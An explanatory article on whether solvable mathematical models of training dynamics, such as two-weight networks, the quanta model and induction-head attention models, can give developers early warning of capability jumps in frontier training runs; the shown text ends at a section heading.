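# Using solvable models of training dynamics to anticipate capability jumps in frontier training runs

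## What is a capability jump, and what would count as a warning of one?

A large language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months of training. Most of its abilities improve gradually, but on a few tasks the model fails for a long time and then, within a small fraction of the training run, starts to succeed reliably. This rapid rise is called a capability jump, and the period before it, when the measured score hardly changes, is called a plateau.

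Plateaus and jumps also appear in neural networks so simple that mathematicians can describe the whole course of training with a formula or a small set of equations. Such a network is called a solvable model, and one can calculate when its jump will come. Nobody has equations like that for a frontier model, one of the most capable models being built at a given time, but developers might still learn from the simple cases what to watch for. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, those that could enable severe harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that people would have a harder time coping if models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws than if the improvement had come predictably.

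### How a frontier training run works

A frontier run has two main stages. In pretraining, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one in twenty gives 3.0. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

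Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power, while scores on individual tasks change less smoothly. Both can happen because the loss is an average over a very large number of tokens. If a skill helps with one token in 100,000 and improves the prediction of that token by 3 nats, acquiring it lowers the loss by 0.00003 nats, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

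In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. At this stage, the quantity to watch is the average score, or reward. Reinforcement learning and other refinements after pretraining account for a growing share of what models can do, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific report on AI risks.

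During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment, which they can load and test later. Each training run of Pythia, a family of small public language models, lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Several model sizes have ten runs, each with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found with these models that changing the seed can change when a jump happens, or whether it happens at all.

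Attention moves information between tokens. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns a weight to every token so far, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs a weighted average of information from those tokens. Heads are arranged in layers, and a head in a later layer can use the outputs of heads in earlier layers.

### The induction circuit

In-context learning means using examples or patterns in the prompt to perform better, without any change to the weights. For example, a model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will give its French translation.

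Copying is the simplest form. Take the text "Vera Lund sat down. Vera", where each name is one token and the expected next token is "Lund". A transformer, the standard design for language models, can predict this with two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends to the token just before each position, so at "Lund" it stores the information that "Vera" came before. At the second "Vera", an induction head in the later layer uses that information to attend to "Lund" and raises its probability as the next token. The rule is A B … A → B, and it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training text. It takes two layers because a single head compares only the tokens themselves, so the induction head can match on what preceded "Lund" only if an earlier head has already stored it.

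This circuit is the best-known example of a structure that forms abruptly in a language model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. At each checkpoint they measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from extra context. The gain stayed below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached 0.4 nats by about 5 billion and stayed there. This means the probability given to the correct token was typically at most 1.16 times higher at the 500th token than at the 50th before the change, and about 1.5 times higher after it. For a large model, this window covered perhaps 1–2% of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the otherwise steady loss curve showed a small bump there.

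Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause. Nearly all the models read the same tokens in the same order, so something in the data might have set the timing. To test for cause, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that every head could draw directly on the preceding token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally never acquire much in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also switched off heads one at a time and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on the induction heads. They had no such test for their largest models, so the evidence there remains correlational.

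A capability jump in the strict sense is a rise from failure to success, and a rise of a quarter of a nat doesn't quite qualify. The same event looks more like one in a smaller, controlled task. The networks in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) had to pick the right label from two shown in the prompt. They chose between the two at random for a while, and then accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction circuits formed.

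### Jumps over training time and jumps across model sizes

All of this happens within single training runs, but much of the public argument about sudden abilities concerns differences between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their examples was three-digit addition, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until the version with 68 billion. Each score comes from a separate, finished model, so the scores don't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually during training.

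People nevertheless cite evidence about jumps during training for jumps across model sizes, and vice versa. They shouldn't do so casually, because one can occur with almost none of the other. The induction circuit forms abruptly during training, yet the amount of in-context learning that results, 0.4 nats, is about the same in models of very different sizes, provided they have more than one layer. Conversely, an ability might grow gradually in every run but start so late that small models finish training before it becomes significant. It would then look like a jump in a comparison of a few finished models of widely spaced sizes.

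Jumps across model sizes and jumps during training are connected. In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned the attention patterns behind a copying task earlier on average and more reliably. If all sizes train for the same number of steps, some small models finish training before they jump, while the large ones jump in time. A threshold in size can therefore result from differences in when models jump during training. This is a reason for optimism about studying training, but a graph of finished models still doesn't forecast a run in progress. Developers want to know about sizes when they plan the next model, but once a run is under way they want to know what will happen in the next few weeks.

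### How a metric can create a jump

Some jumps occur without sudden learning. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no partial credit. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Success on all ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

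When the accuracy per token, p, rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the success rate rises more than fivefold. For a task that needs L tokens, a 1% relative improvement in p brings roughly an L% relative improvement in success. A test with few questions makes the rise look even more abrupt. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 questions on a test, which gives a measured success rate of zero.

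*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this arithmetic to argue against the emergent abilities reported by Wei and colleagues. The paper rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of tokens one would have to change to make each answer right. Under this score, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. When the researchers kept the all-or-nothing score but added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had suspected any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

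The argument is strong, but Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged its premise. They had written that exact matching may hide small compounding gains, and had found that the loss on six emergent tasks was improving in models whose scores were still flat. They argued that this did not let anyone predict where the scores would take off. Jason Wei has also argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The partial-credit score is open to criticism here, because if the correct sum is 4512, an answer of 9512 has only one wrong digit but is off by five thousand. The problem is worse for hacking, where nine-tenths of a working attack may do no damage.

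An all-or-nothing outcome can still be forecast if it follows from something smooth. For a ten-token answer, a forecaster can track the accuracy per token, extend the curve, and raise it to the tenth power to predict when the jump will happen. The difficulty is knowing which smooth quantity to track. CSET notes that researchers found the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. It also asks what the equivalent metric would be for an experiment in which teams spend hundreds of hours drafting plans for a biological attack with a model's help, a question that has no obvious answer.

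Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and their evidence on language models compares finished models, not checkpoints of one run. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints on two collections of exam questions. The models guessed at random until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and the probability they gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until then. The climb after that was gradual, which makes it a bend in the curve and hardly a jump as defined here.

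The Pythia experiments come closer to showing a real jump. The task was to predict one token, so errors couldn't compound, and the probability of the right token jumped from one checkpoint to the next. But a steady rise in log probability looks like a jump when one plots the probability itself. The better evidence is that Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it and recovered most of the gain, so something inside the model had changed. The objection about plotting doesn't apply to the induction result of Olsson and colleagues, who measured it in nats, a logarithmic unit, from the start.

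Both accounts can hold for a single ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model that learns several prerequisites gradually and then combines them into a new circuit, while the benchmark records only the final success. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a change of mechanism. A developer can anticipate a jump caused by the metric with a smoother score alone, but if the mechanism forms abruptly, the developer needs a precursor, a measurable change inside the model that comes before the capability appears.

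### What a warning has to contain

A warning is useful to a developer only if it names the capability, comes before the jump, gives a range of time in which to expect it, and has a known false-alarm rate, meaning that someone has counted how often the same alarm goes off in runs where the capability never appears. These conditions matter because it is easy to look back over a finished run and find something that changed before the jump. "Between 200 and 400 billion tokens from now, this model will begin to complete network intrusions unaided, and alarms of this kind go off in one in ten of the runs where that never happens" would qualify. "The model's internals are changing fast" would not, because it lacks a capability, a time range, and a false-alarm rate.

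People tend to leave out the last condition. Suppose that ten of 100 runs produce the capability, and that an alarm catches nine of them but also goes off in nine of the other 90. Even though the alarm catches most jumps, a developer who hears it should put the chance of a jump at only one half. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For predicting which training texts a model will memorise, Barez and colleagues report an argument that misses matter more than false alarms, because a miss means training a full model that leaks private text, while a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run. Halting a frontier run is expensive, so it is less clear which mistake matters more there.

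Detecting a jump under way is easier than warning of one. The bump in the loss that accompanies induction heads, for example, appears while the heads are forming, and by the time anyone recognises it, the jump is largely over. Most jumps are too small to show in the loss, but a test for a specific ability, repeated at every checkpoint, can catch them. During pretraining, a new ability mostly goes unused until someone prompts the model, so discovering it one checkpoint late may do little harm. In reinforcement learning, a late discovery could do more harm because the model may be running code and using tools while it learns.

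A warning gives developers lead time, the interval between the alarm and the jump. With a few hours, a developer could save checkpoints more often and queue the relevant tests. With a few days, it could tighten limits on which people and systems can access the model, change the remaining training data or tasks, or pause the run. Some tests take much longer. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out trials of whether the model helped people plan biological attacks, far longer than the lead time a mid-run alarm is likely to give. Developers would have to prepare such tests beforehand and use the alarm to decide when to run them. The alarm could also help them schedule work outside the run. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release,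 so that no single failure is decisive. With notice of a particular capability, they could have the deployment and monitoring safeguards ready before releasing the model.

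## How does a solvable model produce a plateau and then a sudden gain?

The smallest network with a plateau has two weights. It multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b, so the output is ab times the input. Suppose the correct output is σ times the input. The network then only has to learn to increase the product s = ab from near zero to σ, the target strength.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows that the training of a much larger network can split into many independent copies of the two-weight problem. The network has two layers of weights and is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. The split is exact if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns in the data. It is a good approximation if the starting weights are small and random.

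### From two weights to a logistic curve

The loss is half the squared error, ½(σ − ab)². Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to how steeply the loss changes with that weight. If the steps are infinitely small, training becomes a differential equation, known as gradient flow:

τ da/dt = b(σ − ab)

τ db/dt = a(σ − ab)

The constant τ, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the time scale. The plateau comes from the factors in front of the brackets, which make a change at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. When both weights are tiny, both change slowly, even though the error is at its largest.

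If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = s. The product rule of calculus then gives one equation for s:

τ ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it runs out of food. While s is small, the bracket is close to σ, and s grows exponentially at the rate 2σ/τ. As s approaches σ, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. With a starting value s₀, the solution is

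s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) e^(−2σt/τ))

and s reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2σ) ln(σ/s₀ − 1).

If σ = τ = 1 and s₀ = 0.000001, each weight starts at 0.001. The half-way point comes at t = 6.9, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 2.2 units of time.

| Time t | Product s | ln s | Loss as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.000055 | −9.8 | 99.99% |
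| 3.45 | 0.00099 | −6.9 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.022 | −3.8 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 0.14 | −2.0 | 74% |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | −0.7 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 1% |

At t = 3.45, halfway through the wait, the loss has fallen by only about 0.2%, so the loss alone shows almost no sign of progress. Meanwhile, ln s has risen steadily by 2 per unit of time and covered half the distance from −13.8 to zero. This makes ln s a nearly ideal precursor in the sense defined earlier.

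Geometrically, the plateau occurs near a saddle point at a = b = 0. Both gradients are zero there, but the loss falls if a and b grow together and rises if one grows while the other turns negative. A network placed exactly at the saddle point would never move, while one that starts nearby leaves slowly and then speeds up. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, every point where the gradients are zero is a saddle point, except the best available solution, so a plateau may be long but it isn't permanent.

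The plateau comes from multiplying one weight by another. A network with a single weight w, which obeys τ dw/dt = σ − w, has no plateau. It learns fastest at the start and gets halfway to σ by t = 0.69. A simplified attention layer also learns without a plateau. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) merges two matrices that a transformer normally multiplies together into one, which makes the equations for the weights linear. The weights then approach their final values exponentially, with no saddle point to escape from.

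### A forecast from two measurements

Suppose that a developer measures s at t = 2 and t = 3 and finds 0.0000546 and 0.000403. The product has grown 7.39-fold, so ln s is rising by 2.0 per unit of time. If this continues, s will reach 0.5 at

t = 3 + ln(0.5/0.000403)/2.0 = 6.6.

The true answer is 6.9. The forecast is slightly early because growth slows as s nears its final value. A developer who knows that the curve is logistic and that σ = 1 can correct for this by tracking ln(s/(σ − s)), which rises in a straight line throughout, and extending that line to get 6.9. Between the two measurements, the loss fell from 99.99% to 99.92% of its starting value, a change that ordinary training noise would hide.

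A forecast made at t = 3 also gives decent lead time. It comes 2.8 time units before the rise passes 10% at t = 5.8, and the rise takes less time than that.

All of this depended on things the developer knew beforehand, including which quantity to measure (s) and what its final value would be. Knowing what to measure is easy with two weights, but a language model has billions, and the developer isn't told which combination of them to track. The final value matters because an exponential curve has no half-way point, so the developer can't date the jump without knowing where growth will stop. A mistake about the final value changes the forecast fairly little. Believing that σ was 0.1 when it was really 1 would move the forecast from 6.6 to 5.4. Measurement error has a similar effect. If the reading at t = 2 is 10% too low and the one at t = 3 is 10% too high, the forecast becomes 6.2.

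### What sets the length of the wait

Signal strength matters much more than the starting weights in the timing formula. Halving σ to 0.5 moves the halfway point from 6.9 to 13.1 and doubles the duration of the rise. Making s₀ a thousand times smaller adds only 3.45 to the wait, because the wait depends on the logarithm of s₀. The duration of the rise stays the same, so smaller starting weights make the jump look more abrupt relative to the plateau before it.

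Even so, the two-weight network barely produces a capability jump in the strict sense. The rise takes about a third as long as training takes to reach the rise's halfway point. For that ratio to fall to a twentieth, s₀ would have to be around 10⁻³⁸.

Depth makes the jump far sharper. For three weights multiplied in a row, all starting equal, the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for deeper networks becomes

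τ ds/dt = 3s^(4/3)(σ − s).

With the same σ, τ and s₀, the halfway point now comes at about t = 99 and the rise takes about 2.0, or 2% of the wait. This looks much more like the jumps that worry people.

It also ruins the forecast, because growth is no longer exponential. Instead, ln s rises slowly for most of the wait and then sharply. A developer who measured s at t = 40 and t = 50 and drew a straight line through ln s would predict the jump at about t = 250, which is far too late. Here s^(−1/3) changes linearly, starting at 100 and falling by 1 per unit of time, and extending that line gives the right answer. So the developer has to know what to measure, where it will stop, and the law by which it grows. Getting the law of growth wrong does the most harm, and the error is dangerous because the jump comes earlier than predicted.

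The structure of the task can matter as much as the network. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines a task's leap as roughly the number of new input variables that a network must learn at once to get any benefit. The paper conjectures that with d input variables, learning time grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than 2, and it proves a version of this for some two-layer networks. With 100 variables, going from a leap of 2 to a leap of 3 would multiply the learning time by about 100. A task is therefore quicker to learn when the network benefits from learning a few variables at a time than when it must learn them all first.

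### One plateau after another

Real data contain many patterns, and a linear network learns them separately. Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into components, each with a strength σ. If the starting weights line up with these components, the network learns each one along a logistic curve, independently of the others.

For example, three components with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25, all starting from s₀ = 0.000001, reach half their final values at t = 6.9, 13.1 and 24.9. The strongest accounts for 76% of the starting loss, the next for 19% and the weakest for 5%, so the loss curve looks like a staircase whose steps get lower and longer. On each flat stretch, the network is near a saddle point where it has learned some components and barely started learning the others. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

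The weaker components also grow while the network learns the strong ones. By t = 5, before the first step down is complete, the component with strength 0.5 has grown about 150-fold, from 0.000001 to 0.00015. Someone who knows where to look can see this precursor of its jump even before the stronger component has jumped.

To check the theory, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features. They generated the features from a branching tree, so some inputs were more closely related than others. They then tracked seven components through training. The calculated curves were close to those of linear networks with small random starting weights and of a network with a nonlinear function between its layers. They warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depended on the problem. A nonlinear network with small weights behaves almost linearly at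 first, but once it stops doing so, we have no reason to expect the formula to remain accurate.

Later work extends the picture well beyond this case, but with weaker guarantees. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) drops the carefully chosen starting weights but proves only the first move from one saddle point to the next. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* also concentrates on the first escape, in deep networks with a common nonlinearity. It shows that a single component dominates the best escape direction in the deeper layers, but it only suggests the rest of the saddle-to-saddle path. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives the broadest account, covering fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In all of them, the network moves from simple solutions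 to more complex ones, where a simple solution needs few hidden units, such as neurons or attention heads.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) found similar plateaus in small transformers, where the loss matched that of simpler prediction rules the model had already learned.

When loss falls in steps, a developer can't tell from the loss whether a plateau is temporary or the end of learning. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) raises a related worry, that a model stuck too long at one saddle point may converge before it learns the more complex features. A developer who stops training on a plateau, finds no dangerous capability and later resumes training could see one appear unexpectedly.

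### Why the total loss looks smooth

Even if a frontier model learns in steps, its loss curve is smooth because the steps are many and tiny. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at scattered times, and each skill lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000. The average loss falls by 0.3 nats in all, but each skill lowers it by only 0.0003.

This explains why the curve is smooth, but not why it follows a power law, in which each doubling of training removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. They also suppose that the model learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common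 quantum helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive number α.

A model that has learned the n most common quanta still incurs avoidable loss on all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to n^−α. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, then after S training steps n is proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), so the avoidable loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, doubling the number of steps reduces the avoidable loss by about 18%.

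Michaud and colleagues tested this on a task called multitask sparse parity. The network receives a string of 100 zeros and ones and a label that identifies one of 500 subtasks. It must learn which three positions in the string matter for each subtask and determine whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The researchers set α to 0.4, so subtask 10 was about 25 times rarer than subtask 1. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all subtasks declined smoothly, roughly as the power law predicts.

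They did not explain how a network's weights produce these drops. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) supplied the equations in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They gave each skill its own pair of weights, multiplied together as in the two-weight network above. Each skill's strength then follows the same logistic curve, but with a growth rate proportional to how often the skill comes up in the data. Adding up all the curves, weighted by frequency, gives the smooth total.

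Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer network on a single parity skill to fix one constant in the model, which allows for the extra time a real network needs to discover the relevant positions. They then used the model to predict when a network would acquire each of five skills. With their setting of α = 0.6, the predicted waits were in the ratio 1 : 3.0 : 5.8 : 9.2 : 13.1. The five skills emerged at about the predicted times, but each took longer to reach full strength than the formula implies, because a real network spreads a skill over several neurons that mature at different speeds. In a small transformer trained on the same kind of task, the emergence times followed the same power law.

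In Nam and colleagues' model, the timing of one observed jump can be used to predict when later ones will come, which is the closest the theory gets to the warning a developer wants. Michaud and colleagues similarly suggested that one could forecast a language model's capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But Nam and colleagues knew every skill and its frequency and had made all the skills equally difficult, while a developer has no such list for the internet.

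### Do skills wait for one another?

The forecast also relies on the skills being independent. Nam and colleagues ensured this by using only inputs that never required two skills at once. In an ordinary network, neurons might respond to several skills and interfere with one another.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that such interference can be harmless. They studied a two-layer network that has to recover many components of different strengths from random inputs, without assuming that it would treat the components separately. The network learns almost nothing about a component until shortly before a definite moment, then learns it quickly. As the number of input variables grows, the time this takes shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the wait before it. The model therefore produces jumps in the strict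 sense, but their sum is still a smooth power law.

As in the two-weight network, the wait is inversely proportional to the strength of the component, but it also depends on how closely the best-placed neuron happens to point in the right direction at the start. In the mildest case that Ren and colleagues cover, halving this initial overlap quadruples the wait. The overlap comes from the random starting weights, so changing the random seed can change when a jump occurs, as Baherwani and colleagues observed in the Pythia runs.

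Skills that build on one another are harder to model. Michaud and colleagues conceded that it might make more sense to arrange the quanta in a hierarchy of dependencies. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these often don't match any skill a person would recognise. This makes quanta hard to use in a forecast, which has to name the skill before it appears.

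Dependencies between skills would also change when each skill arrives. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a Domino model, in which finishing one skill starts the learning of the next. If α is 0.6, the hundredth skill arrives about 1,600 times as late as the first in the quanta model. In the Domino model it arrives only 100 times as late, because the number of skills grows in proportion to training time. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes real networks, but it reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. This suggests that rare skills arrive sooner than their frequency implies. If so, a developer who relied on frequency alone would expect a rare, dangerous skill later than it arrives.

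Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn subtasks discretely. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports Michaud and colleagues, but its model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. The logistic equation partly reconciles the two views, because all its components grow from the start but their visible effects appear one at a time.

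The amount of distinct text matters as well as the length of training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta argument to models that read the same text many times, and assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills. If this assumption is right, a developer who estimates how often a skill comes up should count each distinct example once, however many times the model rereads it.

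### Looking for the steps in real language models

Michaud and colleagues also searched for quanta in the Pythia models by recording the loss of models of different sizes on about ten million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several. They explain this by proposing that most tokens draw on more than one quantum. They may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

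They also grouped tokens by which of the model's weights would need to change to predict them better. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group sizes declined as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory required −1.08, so the result is compatible with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

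The best evidence so far comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They did more than 100 pretraining runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. For each token in a fixed set of test passages, they tracked the loss across checkpoints and fitted an S-shaped curve, similar to the logistic curve above, taking its centre as the token's learning time. They then gave every token the same average curve shape, kept the individual learning times, and summed the curves. The result closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell. So the shape of the total curve depends mainly on when the model learns each token, and very little on differences in shape between the individual curves.

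The model learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from the last few words before those that could be predicted only from a long passage. It learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages early, those in mathematics next, and those in explicit reasoning and code last.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the difficulty, because a matching sum doesn't prove that the steps cause the shape. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of one to ten levels of complexity, all equally common. The model mastered the levels from easiest to hardest. Without a power law in the data, the total loss showed no clear power law and declined almost in a straight line.

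These steps are much smaller than capability jumps. The median drop was about 0.8 nats, so the model's probability for the right token slightly more than doubled. A stretched S-shaped curve can also fit a gradual decline, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the change was sudden. And predicting a token of code is a much simpler task than writing a working program or breaking into a network.

Learning times have some practical use. Wang and colleagues trained a small reference model, used its checkpoints to estimate when it learned each token, and then retrained it from step 2,000 with more of the text it was about to become able to learn. The loss on test passages fell 11% faster. However, the learning times came from a run of the same model that had already gone past that point, and a developer training the largest model yet has no such run.

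## What do solvable attention models predict, and do real language models agree?

A developer with no earlier run to consult would have to calculate from theory when a jump will happen. In-context learning is the best test of whether this is possible. Mathematicians have solved several simplified attention models that learn from examples in the prompt. Induction heads also form in practically every language model with more than one layer, so researchers can compare the solutions with real training runs.

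### Linear attention

Most of this theory concerns a task called in-context linear regression. A prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an output y, all produced by the same hidden rule y = w·x, followed by one more input whose output the network has to predict. Each prompt has a different w, so the network can't memorise it and must infer it from the pairs.

An attention head has three sets of weights. The query and key weights together determine how much one position attends to another, and the value weights determine what information passes between them. An ordinary head applies softmax, a function that turns raw attention scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out softmax, so the output is a product of weights and data, as in the two-weight network.

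The simplest case is Bai and Huang's attention layer, which learns without a plateau. It merges the key and query weights into one matrix and keeps the value weights fixed. Its solution is exact for any finite set of prompts.

Performance on new tasks does change sharply in this model as the number of training tasks increases. With ten input dimensions and 100 pairs per prompt, a network trained on ten regression tasks reduced its training loss almost to zero while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. If there are too few tasks, the data don't constrain some combinations of weights, and the network fits its training prompts without learning the general method.

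The plateau returns once the value weights can also learn. *Training dynamics of in-context learning in linear attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that with merged keys and queries, the loss stays flat and then drops abruptly once. Real transformers keep keys and queries separate, and in that case the loss falls in several drops as the network learns to use first the direction in which the inputs vary most, then the next, and so on.

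One can see why by following a single head and a single direction. Suppose the inputs have variance λ along that direction, the prompts are long, and the value, key and query weights all start at the same small number v₀. Gradient flow then gives

τ dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³)

and the wait is about τ/(λ²v₀). If λ = τ = 1 and v₀ = 0.01, the wait is about 100 units of time, as in the earlier example with three weights in a row. A direction with half the variance takes about 400. With merged keys and queries, only two factors multiply, so growth is exponential. All directions also share the head's value weight, and once that has grown they can all follow, which is why there is only one drop.

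The two versions differ in how much chance affects the timing of a jump. With separate keys and queries, doubling the starting weights halves the wait, while in the two-weight network it only moves the halfway point from 6.9 to 6.2. Since a random seed sets the starting weights, the timing should vary much more from run to run with separate keys and queries. The order in which directions are learned is less sensitive to chance, because a direction with half the variance of another would need starting weights more than four times as large to be learned first.

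### An induction circuit on a gentle slope

A single layer of attention can't form the induction circuit described earlier. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a two-layer model with softmax that can. Its training sequences came from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chains used the same ten symbols, but each had its own table of probabilities for which symbol follows which.

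The network first learns to predict each symbol from how often it has appeared in the sequence so far. After a long time at this stage, it abruptly starts to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which requires an induction head. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion found a general reason for such pauses. When a network follows a rule that looks at too few preceding tokens, it is at a nearly stationary point, where the gradient almost vanishes.

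To calculate the wait, Gibson and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to reduce the transformer to eight parameters, plus some weights for relative position. Most of these stayed at zero during training. Two drove the change: δ, the strength with which the first layer attends to the preceding symbol, and β, the strength with which the second layer looks for earlier occurrences of the current symbol. They correspond to the previous-token head and the induction head. Near the plateau,

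dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)

where N is the length of the sequence, H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is roughly ln N + 0.58, and I and F are constants that depend on the chains.

The right-hand sides don't contain β or δ, so both grow linearly, unlike the weights in the two-weight and three-weight networks. Slight regularities in the data tilt the loss surface toward the solution here, where a rougher calculation would have put a saddle point. For example, a Markov chain returns to the symbol before the current one slightly more often than chance, so attending one step back reduces the loss, even though this has little to do with induction. When β and δ reach about 1, softmax makes attention respond much more strongly, and the loss drops sharply.

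Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the second-to-last symbol of every sequence with a random draw, which removes the regularity behind the growth of δ. The theory predicts that δ then grows with the square of time, and it did. The theory also predicts that the wait grows as N/ln N, and they confirmed this in the reduced model and in a slightly simplified two-layer transformer. If the network learns to predict every symbol in the sequence, as language models do, the wait should grow as 2N/(ln N)². Lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols would then make the wait about 2.6 times as long.

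With a steady push, small differences in the starting weights also have little effect on when the jump happens. The attention models therefore differ in their predictions of both when a jump will happen and how much its timing will vary between seeds.

| Model | Course of the loss | Length of the wait | Effect of doubling the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Huang | Falls from the start | No wait | Small |
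| Linear attention, merged keys and queries | One drop | Depends on the logarithm of the starting weights | Wait slightly shorter |
| Linear attention, separate keys and queries | Several drops | Inversely proportional to the starting weights | Wait halves |
| Gibson and colleagues | Gentle slope, then a cliff | Grows as N/ln N | Almost none |

### What the models leave out

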